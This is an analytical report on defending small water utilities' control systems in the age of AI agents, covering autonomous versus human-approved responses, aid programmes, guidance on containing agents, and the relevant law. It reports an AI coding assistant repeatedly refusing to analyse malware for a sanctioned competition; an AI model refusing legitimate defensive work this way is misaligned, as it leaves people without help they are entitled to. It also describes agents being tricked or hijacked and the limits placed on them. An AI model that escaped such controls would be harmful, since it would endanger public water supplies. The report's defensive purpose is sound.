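The argument for letting an agent respond automatically is mainly speed. In Booz Allen's laboratory, a model got from the perimeter to the control network in just over 16 minutes. Real defenders are usually slower. The Center for Internet Security's *Multiply Endpoint Security's Force at Your Public Utility* cites a SANS survey in which industrial companies often detected incidents within 24 hours, and counts this as an improvement. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* argues that defences have to work at "machine speed" because attackers may otherwise outpace defenders' existing procedures. It also concedes that the strongest results for AI defence still come from controlled or pilot settings.

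Speed alone may not be enough. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) reports that CISA's testers, who attack organisations with their permission, fully compromised two operators of critical infrastructure. One operator's security team isolated machines within minutes, while the other's never noticed the break-in. People who are watching can evidently respond in minutes, and an automatic response would not have helped the second operator unless something had detected the intruder first.

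The argument for requiring human approval begins with the harm an agent can do by isolating the wrong machine. In an office this annoys one employee, but in a plant it can stop the process or leave operators unable to see it. Rodiles Delgado and colleagues argue that fully autonomous responses often lack the awareness of context that critical infrastructure requires, though they admit that human operators also have limited attention. For instance, an agent may have no record that the unfamiliar computer sending commands belongs to a technician repairing the pump.

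False alarms make this worse because real attacks are rare. As an invented example, if a plant suffers one serious attack in ten years and its agent wrongly isolates something once a month, the agent will cut 120 healthy connections for every hostile one. An intruder could also cause such a mistake on purpose. CSIS warns of attacks that turn an AI defence against its owner. An intruder who tricked an agent into cutting off the control centre would achieve much the same result as the July attackers, who locked operators out.

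It is also unclear who would be responsible if an AI agent wrongly stopped a process. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues find no clear legal precedent for whether to blame the AI's developer, the plant's owner or the operator who switched on the automatic mode. Although they sell an AI agent, they expect agents to sort alerts and analyse logs by themselves but people to authorise the isolation of a system.

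That arrangement assumes that someone is available to authorise the action. The pumping station in Clayton County failed at about one in the morning, and at many small utilities nobody would see a request for approval for hours. For them, whether an agent should act alone depends on what it cuts. If the plant can run by itself, cutting the link between office and plant, or a vendor's remote connection, causes little disruption even when the alarm is false. An agent could reasonably do that alone, and 120 false alarms in ten years would only be a nuisance. Disconnecting a PLC from the SCADA server is riskier, and stopping a pump or loading a program should wait for a person's approval. If a plant can't run without its office link, any automatic response would disrupt it, and the utility should probably solve that problem before buying an agent.

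### Help for small utilities in 2026

Several programmes now offer small American utilities security help they could not otherwise afford. Most were announced after the July attacks, and so far they have promised more than they have delivered.

| Programme | Promise | Reported by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Project Watershed 250 (August) | Six months of assessments, repairs and new tools in Texas | Launch and list of companies |
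| Water Watch Center (August) | Free monitoring and advice for rural utilities | Service in 26 states |
| Community Cyber Resilience Foundation (October) | Free equipment, software and training for up to 500 utilities | Launch; an earlier Dragos programme serves more than 100 |

Project Watershed 250 is the White House's pilot with the state of Texas. Axios' *Trump administration launches new program to secure water systems* (2026) reports that the White House had been developing it for months before the attacks. CyberScoop's *‘Watershed 250’ test program in Texas looks to private sector* reports that a dozen companies appeared at the launch on 31 August, including Microsoft, Google Cloud, Amazon Web Services, the AI developer Reflection AI and Dragos. The companies are to test utilities' defences, strengthen the utilities' systems and supply AI tools. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber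 Director, said the aim was to "find out what works" and then extend it to other states.

Participation in the pilot is voluntary, whereas the Biden administration tried to require security audits but withdrew the rule after several states challenged it in court. A voluntary program is easier to start, but it tends to reach utilities that are already interested. Texas Cyber Command's *Texas to lead “Project Watershed 250” cybersecurity pilot* reports more than 7,400 public water systems in the state but gives no target for how many will take part. The pilot will not reach the six-month mark until the end of February 2027, so it is too early to call the lack of results a failure.

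Accenture, a consulting company, set up the Community Cyber Resilience Foundation with Dragos and the SANS Institute. Accenture puts the founders' initial commitment at about $10 million in money and services. Utilities with less than $100 million in annual revenue can apply, and more than 50,000 qualify. The first phase has 500 places, enough for at most 1 percent of them, and would provide an average of about $20,000 each if all the places fill. That could make a real difference to a town with one operator, particularly because the offer includes installation and training as well as software. Greig (2026), in *Tech trio launches $10 million initiative to help under-resourced utilities bolster cybersecurity*, notes that many utilities lack the staff to set up such tools, and that participants can keep the service without a time limit.

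The founders also have a commercial interest. *Accenture Aims For OT Security Push With Dragos Deal* (Alspach, 2026) reported that Accenture agreed in June to buy a majority stake in Dragos, whose product the foundation gives away. Someone other than the founders should therefore measure the results, though the gift is no less useful to a utility that had nothing.

The Water Watch Center is the furthest along, because utilities are already receiving its services. The National Rural Water Association and DEF CON Franklin, a group of volunteer hackers, launched it in August to pay security companies to monitor rural utilities. *Water utilities in 26 states getting free cybersecurity help* (Geller, 2026) reports that it was providing monitoring and assistance in 26 states by 20 November. The number of states does not show how many utilities are covered or whether the service has stopped an intruder.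 Its funding is also uncertain. An earlier article, *Civil-society initiative will pay cybersecurity vendors to protect rural water systems* (Geller, 2026), reported that the organisers were seeking philanthropic grants and that the founder of DEF CON Franklin thought the federal government would ultimately have to step in.

AI agents make up little of this help. The foundation's list covers monitoring software, hardware, installation, training and contact with other utilities, and the Water Watch Center pays for intrusion detection and advice. These are probably the right things to start with for utilities that still have controllers on the open internet.

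AI companies have mainly contributed access to their models. Anthropic gave PNNL access to Claude for the simulated water plant. According to CSIS, leading developers first offered their strongest hacking models in 2026 only to trusted companies and government bodies, partly so that these organisations could repair their defences before attackers had similar tools. This access matters because ordinary versions may refuse defensive work. When Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues tested Claude Code on challenges from the 2025 contest, it repeatedly declined to analyse malicious software, even though they had explained that it was a competition. Alias Robotics sells a competing product, but the reported refusals are believable because the same analysis can help an attacker.

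A rural waterworks is unlikely to be on a list of trusted organisations, and would have nobody to use the model if it were. It is more likely to benefit indirectly, when the maker of its PLC uses AI to find a flaw and publishes a fix that the waterworks can install at its next shutdown. CSIS wants Congress to pay for more direct help to local utilities. Microsoft has sponsored a more modest two-year pilot, run by the Cyber Readiness Institute, that offered basic security training to up to 200 small and medium-sized water utilities.

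## Which safeguards are recommended, and can old plants adopt them?

Free help does little for a utility that doesn't know what to fix first. Official advice on priorities is plentiful, and most of it would have been familiar ten years ago: keep controllers off the internet, divide the network, know what is connected to it, and be able to run the plant by hand. The newer advice concerns AI agents that the plant's owner installs.

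### Four principles for AI in a plant

CISA and its partners set out four principles in their December 2025 guidance on AI in OT.

The first, understanding AI, is mostly about people. The owner, the vendor and any contractor have to agree who is responsible for the system at each stage, from design to maintenance. Operators have to learn how the system can be wrong and how to check its output against, for example, a second sensor, a voltage reading or their own senses. If an agent reports that the water tank is at three metres, someone should know where to find the tank's gauge. Staff also need written instructions for what to do when the output is wrong.

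The second principle is to judge whether the plant needs AI. CISA advises owners to look first for an established technology that would do the job. For example, a utility that wants to pump when electricity is cheap could try a timer. If the utility still wants AI, its contract should let it switch AI features off, specify where its data goes and require the vendor to report signs that the AI gives improper advice. A small town can't easily get these terms from a large vendor unless several utilities buy together.

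Governance and testing come third. Managers, plant engineers and security staff should settle who answers for the AI's decisions before it makes any. Engineers should test the AI on equipment built for testing, then on a realistic copy of the plant, and then on the plant itself. They should also decide in advance how badly it has to perform before the plant goes back to ordinary automation. CISA acknowledges that this is difficult, because international AI standards mostly address office IT and AI systems may not meet the safety standards required of industrial equipment.

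The fourth principle is oversight and safe failure. The owner should list every AI component and everything that relies on it, log each component's inputs and outputs, and keep people involved in critical decisions. Emergency plans should explain how to bypass or replace the AI. In the tank example, the PLC must keep filling the tank correctly if the agent stops. CISA writes, "Ultimately, humans are responsible for functional safety", by which it means physical safety.

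These principles leave a lot to the owner's judgement, including whether an agent may control a pump. CISA advises limiting AI's active control of a plant without a person involved, but doesn't forbid it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners were stricter in May 2026, when they told organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Taken literally, that rules out most write access in a waterworks. The advice differs partly because the May guidance is about agents built on language models, while CISA's December guidance also covers the simpler predictive models that plants have used for years. For a language model, the stricter advice seems right for now.

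### Keeping outsiders away from the controllers

In their August 2026 advisory on Siemens controllers, NSA, CISA, FBI, DOE and EPA recommend that owners first inventory their PLCs, because owners cannot protect devices they don't know they have. Owners should then install critical patches, starting with the controllers that outsiders can reach most easily, and make sure that no controller is accessible from the internet. After that, they should tighten access and improve monitoring. The agencies also ask owners to pass the advisory to their contractors.

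*The Five ICS Cybersecurity Critical Controls* (Lee and Conway, 2022) recommends five controls based on known attacks on industrial companies: an incident response plan written for the plant, a network laid out so that staff can defend it, monitoring of the plant's own traffic, secure remote access, and a way of ranking weaknesses by risk. The list came out a month before ChatGPT, but none of the controls depends on the attacker being a person. Lee and Conway also found that 60 to 95 percent of the advice in the best-known security frameworks concerns prevention, and that many organisations spend as little as 5 percent of their resources on detecting attacks, operating during them and recovering from them.

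That criticism is fair for a large company, but prevention still comes first for a small utility with a pump controller on a public address. Disconnecting the controller from the internet stops an intruder before the attack begins, because an agent working through a list of exposed devices won't find it. The UK National Cyber Security Centre's *Secure connectivity principles for Operational Technology (OT)* (2026) advises owners to scan all of their own internet addresses regularly, including those they think are unused, and to investigate any device that turns up. Disconnection does not stop an agent that is already inside the plant.

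Many plants still need remote access, and the usual advice is to route it through the hardened machine in the buffer zone. Ideally, logging in also requires a second factor, such as a code from a phone, so that a stolen password is not enough. Closing the connection after each job also cuts off an agent working through the vendor's account. CISA recommends recording these sessions in its April 2026 guidance on zero trust, an approach that checks every access request and assumes an intruder may already be inside. Recordings help because network monitoring inside the plant often detects misuse of remote access only when the intruder starts sending harmful commands.

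If a plant sends data to an outside AI system through a one-way gateway, an intruder who takes over that system has no network route back into the plant. The owner may later be tempted to add a second gateway pointing inwards so that the agent can send its advice to the pump. The UK NCSC warns against pairing gateways in this way and relying on software inside the plant to handle whatever arrives, because that software is then exposed to untrusted data.

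### Containing an agent that is already inside

A separate account for the agent keeps its changes identifiable in the logs and lets the owner cancel its access without locking out the operators. The Australian Signals Directorate adds that an agent should be unable to extend its own permissions or alter its own logs, and that its credentials should expire when a job is done, which makes them useless to an intruder who steals them later. Some newer equipment can set permissions for individual values in a PLC, so that an agent might read every level in the system but change only one.

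Fixed limits reject any value from the agent that falls outside a set range, such as a water level below two metres or above four. The UK NCSC recommends checks of this kind at the boundary, and firewalls that can distinguish commands that read data from commands that change it. A limit blocks extreme values whatever their cause, but it allows a value that is usually acceptable but wrong at that moment, such as a level of two metres just before the town's demand for water peaks.

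Independent safety systems cover some of what the limits miss. The switch near the rim only prevents overfilling, so the utility also needs a low-level switch that starts a standby pump or at least sounds an alarm. CISA recommends keeping safety systems on separate network segments. It also suggests that if an intruder reaches a safety system, shutting the plant down early may limit the harm to lost money.

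Monitoring catches attacks that get past these safeguards, provided someone reviews the results. The Siemens advisory recommends that owners watch for commands outside maintenance windows and changes without a matching work order, and compare the programs running on their controllers with a trusted copy. That comparison could have exposed the altered program that the agencies found at one American victim.

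CISA describes two ways to recognise unusual behaviour. In one, the definition of normal is based on past traffic, and in the other, on a written description of what the process is allowed to do. The first suits an old plant that does the same thing every day, but it works less well if an AI agent chooses a new pumping schedule each night, because normal behaviour keeps changing. A written description would still work. It could allow the pump to start at any hour but require the level to stay between two and four metres.

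Operators fall back on manual control when other safeguards fail. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Cyber Threats Put Water Systems at Risk* (2026) reports that attacks in recent years have forced dozens of water utilities to take systems offline, work by hand or suspend billing and customer services. Staff can only run a plant well by hand if they have practised. The UK NCSC wants owners to write and test an isolation plan that lists which connections to cut, what will stop working and whether the vendor's contract allows for a visit in person. CISA wants owners to make backups immediately before and after every change and to keep licensed copies of the engineering software on site, because a saved program can't be loaded without it.

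Lee and Conway suggest choosing two or three real attacks and one feared accident, then talking through each with everyone who would have to respond. A waterworks could use the July attacks, a ransomware case and, as the accident, a tank that runs dry overnight. A waterworks that uses an AI agent should occasionally switch it off for a day to see whether staff struggle without it.

### An agent to advise on pumping

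A small water utility could set up an agent in three ways to help it decide when to run its pumps.

| Design | Benefit | Worst credible failure | Protection that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reads a copy of the plant's data, outside the plant | Finds wasteful pumping and worn pumps | An intruder steals years of operating data, or a wrong report leads managers to buy the wrong pump | All of the plant's own controls, since the agent can't send commands |
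| Recommends settings that an operator enters | A daily schedule that follows prices and demand | The operator enters a plausible schedule that leaves the tank almost empty at the morning peak | The operator's judgement, the PLC's limits, both level switches, manual operation |
| Has write access | Hourly adjustments, even when nobody is on shift | A faulty or hijacked agent holds the level down night after night, and water pressure fails | Limits the agent can't change, both level switches, manual operation if someone arrives in time |

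The copied data store is the safest design by a wide margin, and it works with the oldest equipment because the PLC doesn't have to do anything new. Its weakness is that the copied data can be stolen, so the utility should leave out network diagrams and control programs, which the agent doesn't need for this job.

When an operator enters the agent's advice, the design depends on that person really checking it. A schedule that empties the tank 40 minutes too early is hard to spot, so the operator should see the expected water level for the whole day next to the schedule. Something other than the agent, such as a spreadsheet, should calculate that level.

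Write access has to earn its risk, so it helps to put invented numbers on it. Say the utility spends $40,000 a year on electricity for pumping, and perfect scheduling would save 10 percent, or $4,000. A timer might save $3,000 of that. An agent whose schedule an operator enters each morning might save $3,800, and one with write access the full $4,000. Entering the schedule takes five minutes a day, or about 30 hours a year, which costs $1,200 at $40 an hour. Compared with entered advice, write access is therefore worth

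$200 + $1,200 = $1,400 a year.

Now take the error rate from the earlier example, in which 0.1 percent of changes would cause harm and independent limits stop 95 percent of those. An agent that makes one change an hour would cause

24 × 365 × 0.001 × 0.05 ≈ 0.44 harmful changes a year,

or about one every two years and three months. Write access would pay only if the average harmful change cost less than about $3,200 (1,400 ÷ 0.44). A burned-out pump or a day of boil-water notices could easily cost more, and this leaves out the chance that somebody hijacks the agent.

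The entered advice is also worse value than the timer. It saves $800 more but takes $1,200 of the operator's time, not counting the cost of the agent. The result might differ for a larger utility with a dozen pumps, hourly electricity prices and an operator already at the screen. This utility should probably buy the timer, and perhaps use an agent on the copied data to look for worn pumps.

The Australian Signals Directorate recommends extending an agent's freedom in stages. If the utility later wants the agent to do more, it could first compare the agent's advice with what the operators did, over a period that includes a winter, and then let operators enter the settings the agent recommends. If the utility ever grants write access, it should accept only a single number from the agent, passed through a checking server in the buffer zone, and have the PLC return to its ordinary settings when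 no valid number arrives. Most failures would then have little effect, but the utility would have to give up a purely one-way connection.

### What old equipment and small staffs allow

The cheapest measures are also among the most useful. Unplugging a modem, changing a default password and turning a controller's key to the locked position cost almost nothing, though without the modem somebody may have to drive to the tank to read its level. A float switch is fairly cheap. Replacing the controllers or rebuilding the network costs far more, and public money doesn't always go to the smallest systems. The EPA has announced $11.75 million for ten projects that protect drinking water from cyberattacks and extreme weather, but the grants are for midsize and large systems.

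CISA acknowledges that putting an inventory and monitoring tool on every part of a plant's network may cost too much, and suggests placing sensors where they cover the largest or most important parts. For a small waterworks, that probably means monitoring the connection between the office and the plant, and listing the equipment everywhere else in a notebook. The notebook won't detect an intruder, but it will record devices such as a modem that a contractor installed years ago.

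Staffing is harder to solve. CISA wants owners to review their response plans every quarter and test them every year, which is reasonable for an electricity company, but a town with one operator would probably struggle to keep up. More guidance won't add staff, and reading it might add to that operator's workload. *The US needs a real plan to defend its water systems* (2026), an opinion piece, calls for stronger defences at large utilities and hands-on help for small ones, which seems the right division.

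The need for a shutdown delays some measures much more than others. Changing the software in a PLC, or switching on its password protection, may have to wait months for a planned outage. Installing a new firewall or remote access server at the boundary may only briefly interrupt the office link, and staff can update it later without stopping the pump. The UK NCSC therefore advises owners to spend on modern boundary equipment that they can easily replace. CISA recommends patching boundary and remote access equipment more often than the controllers behind it.

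Missing authentication is the obstacle that money and staff can't fully remove while the old device stays in service. CISA says that applying office zero trust tools wholesale to OT is "neither reasonable nor feasible", partly because so many devices can't verify who is contacting them. A gateway placed in front of the device can verify the sender's identity instead, then pass the command on in the old format. Likewise, a server can enforce the agent's separate account when the PLC doesn't support accounts. But an intruder who gets behind the gateway can still send the PLC commands without authentication.

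For this reason, the UK NCSC says that owners shouldn't rely on obsolete products to enforce security, and should treat the protections around them as temporary while they plan a replacement. This advice applies to the tank's four-metre limit, which is set in an old PLC. The limit is still worth having because it will stop a mistake by an agent that can't change the PLC's program, but the utility should count only on the switches to stop an intruder who can.

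Control rooms also need emergency accounts that bypass the usual checks, and the UK NCSC wants any use of them to trigger the highest alarm level. At a small utility, that alarm may go to the person who used the account, so a neighbouring utility or a monitoring service should receive it too.

### Is there time for a person to approve?

Human approval appears in almost all the guidance on AI agents, and whether it works depends on how fast the process moves. In the earlier example, the level in a tank with a floor of 50 square metres rose 0.8 metres an hour. If the pump fails to stop at four metres, the water reaches the five-metre rim in

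1 ÷ 0.8 = 1.25 hours, or 75 minutes.

An operator at home 40 minutes away who notices the alarm within 10 minutes will arrive with 25 minutes to spare. But the tank can run dry more quickly. If the pump stops when the tank is at two metres and the town is using 120 cubic metres an hour, the remaining 100 cubic metres will last 50 minutes, so the tank will be empty when the operator arrives.

At a waterworks, a person has ample time to approve the next day's schedule and can respond to some failures in time. At an electrical substation, protection may have to act within milliseconds, which is too fast for human approval. The protection there has to act automatically, and the substation's owner should not give a language model any part in that decision.

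The Australian Signals Directorate says that designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval. They can base the decision on how much harm an action could do and whether it could be undone. The Directorate also wants agents to stop and ask when they are unsure, which is safe only if the plant stays safe while the agent waits. If an agent with write access stops halfway through a change overnight, the PLC needs settings that will keep the town supplied until someone can respond.

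CISA advises owners to specify in advance who may disconnect the plant and under what conditions, so that the operator on duty doesn't have to find a manager first in an emergency. An agent could help by gathering the readings the operator needs, as long as the operator can also see them without the agent.

### What the law requires

This advice is mostly voluntary. CISA states that its December 2025 principles impose no requirements, and the UK NCSC calls its own "goals rather than minimum requirements". Binding rules exist, but they vary by sector, country and company size.

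In the United States, the electricity industry's NERC CIP standards are mandatory for owners of the high-voltage grid and large power stations. The Transportation Security Administration issued mandatory security directives for pipelines after the Colonial attack. The rules for water systems are lighter. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires community water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks every five years, including risks to their computer systems, and to prepare an emergency response plan. The smallest of these had to certify their latest assessments by 30 June 2026 and have six months from certification to update their plans. The law doesn't require them to take controllers off the internet, and it doesn't cover systems that serve 3,300 people or fewer.

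CIRCIA, a US law passed in 2022, will require critical infrastructure companies to report serious incidents within 72 hours, but only once CISA's final rule takes effect. CISA missed the original October 2025 deadline for that rule. Greig (2026), in *Cyber experts call on CISA to create mandatory federal OT rules*, reports that an industry coalition asked in October for a binding directive on federal agencies' own equipment. The directive would matter because federal civilian agencies use more than 8,000 buildings with heating, power, access and water controls, but it wouldn't apply to a town's waterworks.

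The European Union has broader rules. Its NIS2 directive covers energy, drinking water, waste water and many manufacturers, and requires measures such as access control, incident handling and plans to keep services running. Companies must give a first warning of a significant incident within 24 hours. Member states had until 17 October 2024 to write the directive into national law, and many were late. The directive generally exempts companies with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover, so many small waterworks are not covered, as is also the case under US rules.

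The EU's AI Act classes AI as high-risk when it serves as a safety component in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity. An agent that keeps a tank within safe limits probably meets that definition, but one that suggests a cheaper pumping schedule may well not. The maker of a high-risk system must provide for human oversight, logging and reliable performance. These duties were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until December 2027 at the latest for uses like these. A utility should therefore check which date is in force before it signs a contract.

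Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited flaws in their products, including older products. From 11 December 2027, new products will also have to meet security requirements in their design. Products already on the market by then are exempt from those design requirements unless somebody substantially modifies them, so the PLC at the tank can go on accepting commands from anyone who can connect to it.
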